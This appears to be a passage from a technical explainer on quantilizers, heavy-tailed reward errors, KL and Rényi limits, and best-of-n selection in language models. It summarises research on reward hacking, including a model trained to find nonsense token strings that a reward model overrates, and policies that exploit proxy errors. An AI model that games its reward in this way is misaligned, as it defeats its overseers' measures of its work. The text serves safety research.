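Ranking plans by expected reward removes the effect of luck but makes the ranking depend on very unlikely outcomes. Suppose plan 3 normally scores 3 but has a one-in-a-million chance of an extra billion points. That chance adds 1,000 to its expected score, which moves it from near the bottom of the list to the top. The quantilizer with q = 0.05 then picks plan 3 one time in five, even though the plan will almost certainly score 3.

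If every plan has some chance of a jackpot, the whole ranking can change. With a jackpot of a trillion points, a difference of one in ten billion in the chance of winning is worth 100 points, which is more than the difference between the best and worst of the original plans. Nobody can estimate probabilities that accurately, so the ranking mostly reflects errors in the estimates. If these errors are unrelated to ordinary quality, the plans in the top 5 per cent score about 50.5 in ordinary circumstances, the same as for imitation, and the designers have accepted a cost limit of 20k for no real benefit.

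A small simulation doesn't solve this. If the agent runs plan 3 a thousand times, it has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the jackpot, so it will usually estimate a score of 3. If the jackpot does appear, the billion points divided by a thousand runs add at least a million to the estimate, a thousand times the correct amount. The estimate is right in expectation, but in any one simulation it is nearly always far too low or far too high.

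### Bounded utilities

Designers can limit the effect of jackpots by capping how much any outcome counts. With a cap of 100, a one-in-a-million chance can add at most 0.0001 to an expected score, so plan 3 stays near the bottom. The cap must apply to each outcome before the agent averages them. If the designers instead cap the expected score, plan 3's 1,003 becomes 100, and it ties for first place.

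A ceiling also helps the best-guarantee rule in the plan 1 example. If plan 1's score of 1,000,000 counts as 100, the rule with k = 0.15 keeps six plans instead of one, and the agent picks plan 1 one time in six. The ceiling doesn't fully correct the error in plan 1's score, since the plan still appears to be as good as the best real plan.

Lowering the ceiling makes the agent less likely to pick plan 1 by mistake. With a ceiling of 60, plans 60 to 100 and plan 1 all tie for the top score. If the agent chooses among ties in proportion to base probability, its chance of picking plan 1 is one in 42, or 2.4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without a ceiling. When plan 1 is actually worth 1, the average true reward is about 78, almost the same as the 79 the agent gets without a ceiling. But the agent can no longer distinguish a plan worth 60 from one worth 100, and if plan 1 is actually worth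 a million, the agent almost never picks it.

A commenter on *When to use quantilization* compared this to pass/fail grading. Suppose teaching to the test raises pupils' scores but harms real learning. If teachers' pay keeps rising with the scores, every teacher has a reason to teach to the test. If the only reward is a bonus for passing a suitable cutoff, good teachers who care about learning can expect to earn it without teaching to the test, though weak teachers may still do so. Carey replied that a quantilizer corresponds to hiring at random from the teachers above a cutoff, and that nothing in the theory prevents the teachers from exploiting the test as far as they can. If enough of them do, a ceiling or a cutoff won't separate good teachers from the rest.

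Designers who don't know where to cap rewards can replace each reward with its percentile. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method for training language models in which an answer's reward becomes the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. Training then shifts probability towards high percentiles, and a parameter β controls how strongly. At β = 0.01, only answers in about the top 5 per cent become more likely than under the reference model.

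This also gives a cap on the probability ratio. The ideal policy weights each answer by e^(t/β), where t is its percentile. For continuous rewards, t is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference model, so the highest possible ratio is

1/[β(1 − e^(−1/β))]

For small β, this cap is almost exactly 1/β, the same as for a quantilizer with q = β. With the hundred plans and β = 0.05, the agent picks the plan with the extreme reward 18 per cent of the time, however high its score. If it used the raw scores, it would pick that plan almost every time. But percentiles discard the size of the differences between scores, so a plan that is slightly better than the next one gains as much as a plan that is a thousand times better, if both move up the same number of places.

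### Ranking by a quantile of outcomes

An agent can also rank each action by a quantile of its possible outcomes, such as the median, and then choose at random from the top fraction of actions as usual. Plan 3's median is 3, no matter how large a reward it might give one time in a million. The cap of 1/q holds for any ranking, including this one.

Rostek gives two reasons for judging actions by quantiles: quantiles are robust to heavy tails and outliers, and they exist even when the mean doesn't. If several actions have infinite expected rewards, an agent can't rank them by expectation, but it can still compare their medians. Finding a quantile also requires only an ordering of the outcomes from worst to best. Rostek cites a result by the economist Christopher Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only rules that use just this ordering and never rate an action above another whose outcomes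 are at least as good throughout the distribution.

The drawback is that the agent ignores how good or bad the other outcomes are. Suppose someone has 100 points to bet at even odds, with a 60 per cent chance of winning each bet. Staking everything on one bet gives a median of 200, while ten independent bets of 10 points give a median of 120. Both have a mean of 120. Someone who maximises the median chooses the single bet, which loses everything 40 per cent of the time, while the ten bets do so about one time in 10,000. Rostek therefore advises against the rule where the spread of outcomes matters, because it gives no preference for diversification.

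An agent that ranks plans by a quantile, such as the median, can also change its mind when it decides in stages. Suppose an agent has a 40 per cent chance of getting nothing at the start. Otherwise, it can take 50 points for certain or a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of 90 points and nothing otherwise. At the start, the agent plans to take the 50 points, because that plan has a median of 50, while a plan to gamble pays only 36 per cent of the time and so has a median of zero. Once the agent has survived the first stage, the gamble's median is 90, so it switches to the gamble. Gilbert and Weng handle this by having the agent choose a policy at the start and stick to it.

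The quantile of a mixture isn't generally the average of the quantiles. If an agent takes an action worth 100 with probability 0.6 and an action worth zero otherwise, its median reward is 100, but the average of the two actions' medians, weighted by probability, is 60. This matters for a quantilizer because it always mixes actions. Selecting the actions with the highest medians gives the highest average of medians that the cap allows, but the median of the agent's reward could be higher or lower than that average.

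The most serious objection comes from a finance paper, *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2018), which considers an investor who chooses a position to minimize its measured risk. If the measure is Value-at-Risk, which is a quantile of the losses, the best position concentrates all the severe losses in an event just too rare to affect that quantile. If the investor has slightly underestimated the event's probability, the severe losses do affect it.

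Suppose an agent ranks plans by the 10th percentile of their reward. A plan that gives a reward of 60 with probability 0.91 and minus a million with probability 0.09 has a 10th percentile of 60, so it ranks above a plan that always gives 50. If the true probability of the bad outcome is 0.11, the 10th percentile is minus a million.

Embrechts and colleagues illustrate this with an investor who assumes that losses follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 5. They compare Value-at-Risk at the 99 per cent level with expected shortfall at the 97.5 per cent level. When the true losses have a slightly heavier tail than assumed, a position optimised for Value-at-Risk has a much higher Value-at-Risk than the investor expected, while the expected shortfall of a position optimised for that measure hardly changes. They conclude that every risk measure gets worse when it becomes a target, but that Value-at-Risk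 is among the worst affected.

Cont and colleagues found the quantile more robust than expected shortfall when the investments are fixed and the data vary. Embrechts and colleagues let the investor choose the investments to suit the measure, which is why their result seems to contradict that finding. A quantilizer's threshold M resembles the fixed case, because the base distribution is set before the agent chooses and the agent can't change it. A ranking by outcome quantiles resembles the optimised case, because plans can rank highest by placing their losses just beyond the quantile, where they don't affect the ranking.

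The quantilizer still limits the damage, because with q = 0.05 it can make such plans at most 20 times as likely as under the base distribution. But the plans' losses no longer lower their ranking, so the designers have to include those losses when they estimate k.

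## Heavy-tailed reward errors and cutting off the top

One absurd score is easy to picture as a typing error. But a learned reward is slightly wrong about almost every action and badly wrong about a few. Write the proxy reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true reward and X is the error. X is the same quantity as cost, except that it may now be negative. What a high score reveals about V depends on how often large errors occur compared with large true rewards.

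Suppose half of base actions are good, with V = 10, and half are useless, with V = 0. The error is independent of V. The table gives the average true reward of a quantilizer's choices for three error distributions: normal with standard deviation 5, exponential with mean 5, and Pareto with exponent 2 and minimum 1.

| Kept fraction q | Normal error | Exponential error | Pareto error |
|---|---|---|---|
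| 0.1 | 9.89 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 0.01 | 9.99 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| 0.0001 | 10.00 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.000001 | 10.00 | 8.8 | 5.1 |

With normal errors, being more selective always helps. With exponential errors, a good action is 7.4 times as likely as a useless one to reach any threshold above 10, so further selection makes no difference. With Pareto errors, a good action reaches a score of 20 four times as often as a useless one, because it needs an error of only 10 instead of 20. To reach 1,000, it needs an error of 990 instead of 1,000, which is almost as unlikely. The most selective agent therefore gets an almost even mix of good and useless actions, as it would by imitating. The best fraction here is about 0.5, which gives an average of 9.9.

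Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. They consider an agent that picks at random among actions with U of at least t, which is the fixed-threshold agent described earlier. V must have a finite mean and be independent of X. X must be *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail, and the tail of V must be lighter than that of X by a factor of more than t. Then, as t rises,

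E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]

The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges. If V is ordinary, the error has to supply nearly all of the threshold t, and a heavy tail is so flat at that distance that a slightly higher V barely improves an action's chance of reaching t. A very low V would need an even larger error. A moderately high V would still need a large error, and the two together are much rarer than a single error large enough to reach t. A V close to t is also much rarer than an error of that size. As t goes to infinity, the actions that reach it are therefore almost all ordinary ones, in their usual proportions.

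If the tail of X instead falls faster than any exponential and V is unbounded, the average true reward of the accepted actions grows without limit. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the three patterns in the table hold more generally when true reward is bounded. The paper also shows that true reward can start to decline very late. In simulations of best-of-n with up to 512 draws, true reward always declined eventually when errors came from a Student's t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the tail is still heavy, but true reward had not stopped rising at 512 draws.

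Kwa and colleagues call the return to the base average "catastrophic Goodhart". If the errors are independent of the true reward, the agent loses only what selection had gained. In these limits, its average true reward can fall below an imitator's only if the errors are related to the true reward.

Light-tailed errors don't prevent that. Gui and colleagues consider normal errors whose spread varies with the true reward. Extreme scores then come from the actions with the most variable errors, even if those actions are the worst. In one set of simulations, true rewards ran from about −1.73 to 1.73, and the true reward from best-of-n fell by up to 1.94 from its peak and ended below that of random choice. In one of the failing cases, the scores still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so the reward would have looked mostly sound in an ordinary check.

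Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward, V, is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Actions with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others have no error. The average true reward of the top-scoring actions tends to 1, not to zero as they state, because among the actions with errors, those with V near 1 need the smallest errors to score highly. Their point still holds, since the average true reward would grow without limit if the errors were independent of V.

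### A KL limit and a cap on the probability ratio

Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting a model's KL divergence from the original model, as developers often do in training, can fail completely when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. For any KL limit, however small, there are policies within it whose average proxy reward is arbitrarily high.

The proof gives a probability of c/t to scores above t. This raises the average by roughly c or more, at a KL cost of at most about

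(c/t) × log[1/P(U > t)]

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises.

This is easy when the proxy reward itself follows the same Pareto distribution. The average reward is 2, but the top 10^-12 fraction of actions scores two million on average.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Largest probability ratio | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
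| Base distribution | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Moves 0.001 of probability to the top 10^-12 | 0.02 | 1 billion | 2,002 |
| Moves 0.000001 of probability to the top 10^-18 | 0.00003 | 1 trillion | 2,002 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 20 |

No policy with a ratio of at most 100 can average more than 20. If the top 10^-12 of actions are disasters, the policy in the second row causes a disaster in one of every thousand choices, while the quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten billion. Yet the quantilizer's KL divergence is more than 200 times larger, so anyone who monitored only KL would think the quantilizer was the more dangerous of the two.

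A KL limit bounds the average reward when rewards have light tails. If rewards are normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the limit, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow during training, in which case true reward could grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL at a fixed value. An agent that already hacks its reward occasionally can raise its score by making those hacks more extreme, and can let its ordinary answers get worse to stay within the limit. A bounded reward would prevent this, but it would also remove a trading agent's incentive to seek very large profits and avoid very large losses.

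A cap on the ratio limits the expected error to k/q for any tail, but a heavy tail makes k hard to measure. For Pareto errors with exponent 1.1, k is 11, and half of it comes from the 1 in 2,048 actions with the largest errors. An evaluator who checks 500 draws has a 78 per cent chance of seeing none of those actions, and would then estimate k at about 5.5 on average.

### Between KL and the cap

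Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond to this result by limiting the Rényi divergence of some order α above 1, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. They show that, unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring actions, the policy with the most proxy reward multiplies each base probability by a factor proportional to

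(U − t)^(1/(α − 1))

for scores above a threshold t, and by zero for scores below it. At α = 2, the factor rises in a straight line above t. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero and every action above t gets the same factor, which is the quantilizer's rule. KL is the limit of the same family as α approaches 1.

Intermediate orders work only if the tail is thin enough. Hölder's inequality bounds the average reward if the rewards have a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). Order 2 therefore requires a finite variance, which the Pareto distribution with exponent 2 doesn't have, but any order above 2 would work for that distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee for tails that fall at least exponentially in some power of the reward, which excludes all Pareto tails. The cap on the ratio requires only a finite mean.

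To test this, they trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true reward. They made the training reward heavy-tailed by raising its absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the stand-in reward rose and then collapsed as the language model moved away from its starting point. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off.

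In a second experiment, Qwen3-1.7B learned to attack a reward model by searching for strings of *tokens* (word fragments) that earn high scores even if they make no sense. A separate model's score again rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but not under orders 2 and 4.

These results support the theory but leave some doubt about how much the order of the Rényi divergence matters. Every run used the same penalty coefficient, and Rényi divergence of a higher order is never smaller than KL, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty. The stand-in for true reward was also a reward model. Raising rewards to a power doesn't change their ranking, so it would have had no effect on a quantilizer or on best-of-n.

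### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models, and 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. The rewards looked approximately normal, except for Starling's on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

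They then searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one scored only about two points more than ordinary text, and Llama's probability of producing it was about e^-1340. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make the sequence only 100 times as likely, so it would never appear in practice.

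Other researchers have nevertheless seen true reward fall when they optimised small reward models hard. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on the true reward. A better search might also find heavier tails, because 16,000 draws give almost no information about actions much rarer than one in 16,000.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, calculate how many labels it takes to find rare errors in an automated judge's scores. In their setup, the base model produces one good output and many kinds of bad output, and the judge overrates all the bad ones. Each label corrects the judge's score only for the output that was labelled. Suppose there are 100 kinds of bad output with a combined base probability of 0.001. Their bound implies that after 71,000 labelled draws from the base model, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that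 a dozen or more kinds are still uncorrected. About 1,500 labels would be enough if the draws came from an *envelope* distribution, which favours the outputs that later optimisation might make common. In their experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with base-model samples did not.

Evaluators have an easier task if they check only the draws a quantilizer can choose. If the bad outputs rank highest and q is 0.01, one in ten of those draws is bad.

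### Why not discard the very top as well?

If the worst errors have the highest scores, an agent could sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles. It would keep 9 per cent of the base distribution, so the largest probability ratio would be 1/0.09, or about 11.1, compared with 10 if it kept the whole top tenth. If rewards were normally distributed, the average proxy reward would fall from 1.755 to 1.654 standard deviations above the mean.

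Taylor's theorem therefore gives no reason to discard the top 1 per cent. Its adversary can put the cost anywhere, so it puts the cost on whatever the designers keep. The agent then gets less proxy reward and has a higher upper bound on expected cost.

Designers who know more about the errors may still gain by discarding the top slice. This raises the average true reward exactly when the slice has a lower average than the rest of the kept actions. In the example with good and useless actions, Pareto errors give the top 1 per cent an average true reward of 8.4, compared with 9.67 for the top 10 per cent as a whole. Discarding the top 1 per cent raises the average to 9.81. With normal errors, the top 1 per cent has a higher average than the rest, and discarding it lowers the overall average from 9.89 to 9.88.

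The gain is larger if one exploit outranks everything else. In the earlier case of 900 ordinary plans, 99 skilled ones and one exploit, keeping the top 100 gives an average true reward of 70.2. Removing only the top plan, which is the exploit, raises the average to 80. But if the exploit ranked just below the skilled plans, removing the top plan would raise the chance of choosing the exploit from one in 100 to one in 99.

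According to Gillen, whether to cut off the top depends on what the designers assume about the reward errors. If the proxy gets worse quickly enough towards the top, cutting the top off can be best, as in some of his toy examples.

A different assumption leads in the opposite direction. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume a limit ε² on the average *squared* error under the base distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a quantilizer's expected error is then at most

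ε/√q

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.01, this limit is 1, compared with 10 if we know only that the average size of the error is at most 0.1. But the quantilizer is no longer the best strategy under this assumption. The best one has the same form as the order-2 Rényi policy. Its probability ratio rises linearly above a threshold, so it favours the highest-reward actions instead of discarding them. Squaring makes large errors count more towards the limit, so the adversary has to spread its errors over more actions.

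### Choosing one percentile

An agent could go further and always take the action at the 99th percentile. Gillen agrees that if the designers know the distributions of V and X, they can calculate the best percentile and have the agent take the action at that percentile every time. Randomising protects against the worst case, but an agent that knows the error distribution isn't facing the worst case.

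In the example with Pareto errors, the best score to aim for is 11, close to the median. A good action scores at least 11 and a useless action rarely scores that high, so an action that scores exactly 11 has a 99.9 per cent probability of being good. That probability falls to 89 per cent at a score of 20 and 58 per cent at 100.

If the designers are slightly wrong and the smallest error is 1.1 instead of 1, good actions score at least 11.1 and every action that scores 11 is useless. The agent's average true reward then drops from almost 10 to zero. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the same mistake lowers the average only from 9.67 to 9.61. Few real distributions have such a sharp edge, but Gillen warns that the best percentile can be quite sensitive to small errors in what the designers know about the distributions.

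His team at AI Safety Camp studied this problem in 2023 and concluded that an agent with correct beliefs about V and X should take the action with the highest expected true reward given the action's proxy score. Such an agent expects high scores to be partly error and allows for it. In one of their examples, true rewards lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the errors were normal with a standard deviation that varied randomly between actions. The best proxy score to choose was close to zero, and very high scores carried almost no information about the true reward.

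However, designers can't give an agent perfectly correct beliefs. If it maximises expected true reward according to an estimated distribution, the estimate becomes a new proxy, and the agent seeks out actions for which the estimate is too optimistic. The team thought that modelling this second kind of error would only recreate the same problem at a higher level.

They also found that discarding the highest scores can leave bad regions in place. When they combined three sources of error with different averages, the expected true reward rose and fell several times as the score increased, so some bad regions were in the middle of the range. They had not finished testing whether soft optimisation, the family of methods that includes quantilizers, does better than maximising an estimated expectation.

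### Best-of-n in language models

Researchers have tested best-of-n much more often than quantilizers. At n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1 per cent of the base distribution, so the reward model's errors there matter far more than its average accuracy.

Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics datasets, MATH-500 and GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers, with or without the question. When the question was included, accuracy showed no statistically supported decline for any reward model at any n up to 256. The clearest failure occurred when the Tulu reward model scored MATH-500 answers without the question. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.2 to 8.8 points.

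The missing question doesn't fully explain this. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual format but masked the question, accuracy peaked at n = 96 and the later drop was not significant.

They recommend measuring the *tail excess*, which is the average true reward of the top-scoring answers minus the average for all answers. This difference is what a quantilizer gains over an imitator. For Tulu on MATH-500, the accuracy of the top 1 per cent of answers was 5.4 percentage points above average when the model saw the question, and 3.1 points below average when it saw only the answers. By this estimate, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have raised accuracy in the first case and lowered it in the second.

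Gui and colleagues also examined public data on five tasks, with answers from four language models and 32 answers per question. Failures at the top were rare and occurred only in code generation. With 32 answers, though, the data can't show much about kept fractions below about 3 per cent. They then used half of the questions in each task to decide whether to cap n, and tested the cap on the other half. This did about as well as a softened version of best-of-n.

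*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also analyses when further selection starts to lower true reward. Gui and colleagues prove that true reward under best-of-n can't change direction more often as n grows than true reward does as rank increases. If true reward rises with rank and then falls, developers can safely stop at the first value of n where accuracy drops.

### Softer and more pessimistic selection

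Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n, the randomised version, with the language model Olmo-2 1B. They used prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and had another language model judge harmlessness. With up to 256 draws, they compared a strong reward model, ArmoRM 8B, with a weak one, Beaver 7B. With the weak model, ordinary best-of-n got worse as n became large, and soft selection reduced the damage. Both effects were small, because all the harmlessness scores with the weak model lay between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. With the strong model, the scores ranged up to about 0.85.

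*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar test on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It fixes n at 75 and compares four degrees of softness with ordinary best-of-n on 60 cases, each repeated ten times. No setting was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. The paper calls the improvement modest.

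Softening reduces the influence of the top score whether or not that score is trustworthy. Pessimistic methods are meant to lower the scores that are most likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows, and propose InferenceTimePessimism, which uses rejection sampling to penalise large probability ratios. On GSM8K, with the OASST reward model and several base models, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy levelled off instead, because beyond a certain n further draws no longer raised its proxy reward.

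*From Curiosity to Caution* instead subtracts a penalty from the score of each answer that looks unlike the model's typical answers, then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. The method depends on the penalty being small for good answers and large for answers that exploit the reward, but an unusual answer may also be unusually good. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to be pessimistic. It reports that reinforcement learning needed no KL limit with this reward model, whereas the limit made a large difference with an ordinary one.

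*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) sets the level of caution by estimating how heavy the tail of the scores is. It reports better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. The method needs no labelled answers, so it takes less work than measuring the tail excess. But scores can also have a heavy tail because a few answers really are far better than the rest, and a cautious setting would then discard the best ones.

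### Which of these methods are quantilizers

None of these language-model experiments used a quantilizer. Their methods are also meant to limit the influence of top scores, but most of them weight actions differently and give a different guarantee.

| Method | How it changes base probabilities | Limit on the probability ratio | Is it a quantilizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the top fraction q | Same factor for all kept actions | 1/q | Yes |
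| Random choice above a fixed threshold t | Same factor for all kept actions | 1/P(U ≥ t) | Yes, but the fraction isn't fixed |
| Limit on the infinite-order Rényi divergence | Same factor above the threshold | e to the power of the limit | Yes, if it maximises proxy reward |
| Random choice between the 90th and 99th percentiles | Same factor within the band | 11.1 | No, it discards the top |
| Best-of-n | Factor rises with rank | n | No |
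| Soft best-of-n | Factor rises with score | At most n | No |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Factor rises with score above a threshold | Depends on the range of scores | No |
| Training with a KL limit | Factor rises exponentially with score | None in general | No |

A pessimistic reward changes the scores without specifying how to select among them, so it belongs to neither group. A quantilizer could use one. The limit of 1/q would still hold, and the penalty might move some of the exploits out of the kept fraction.
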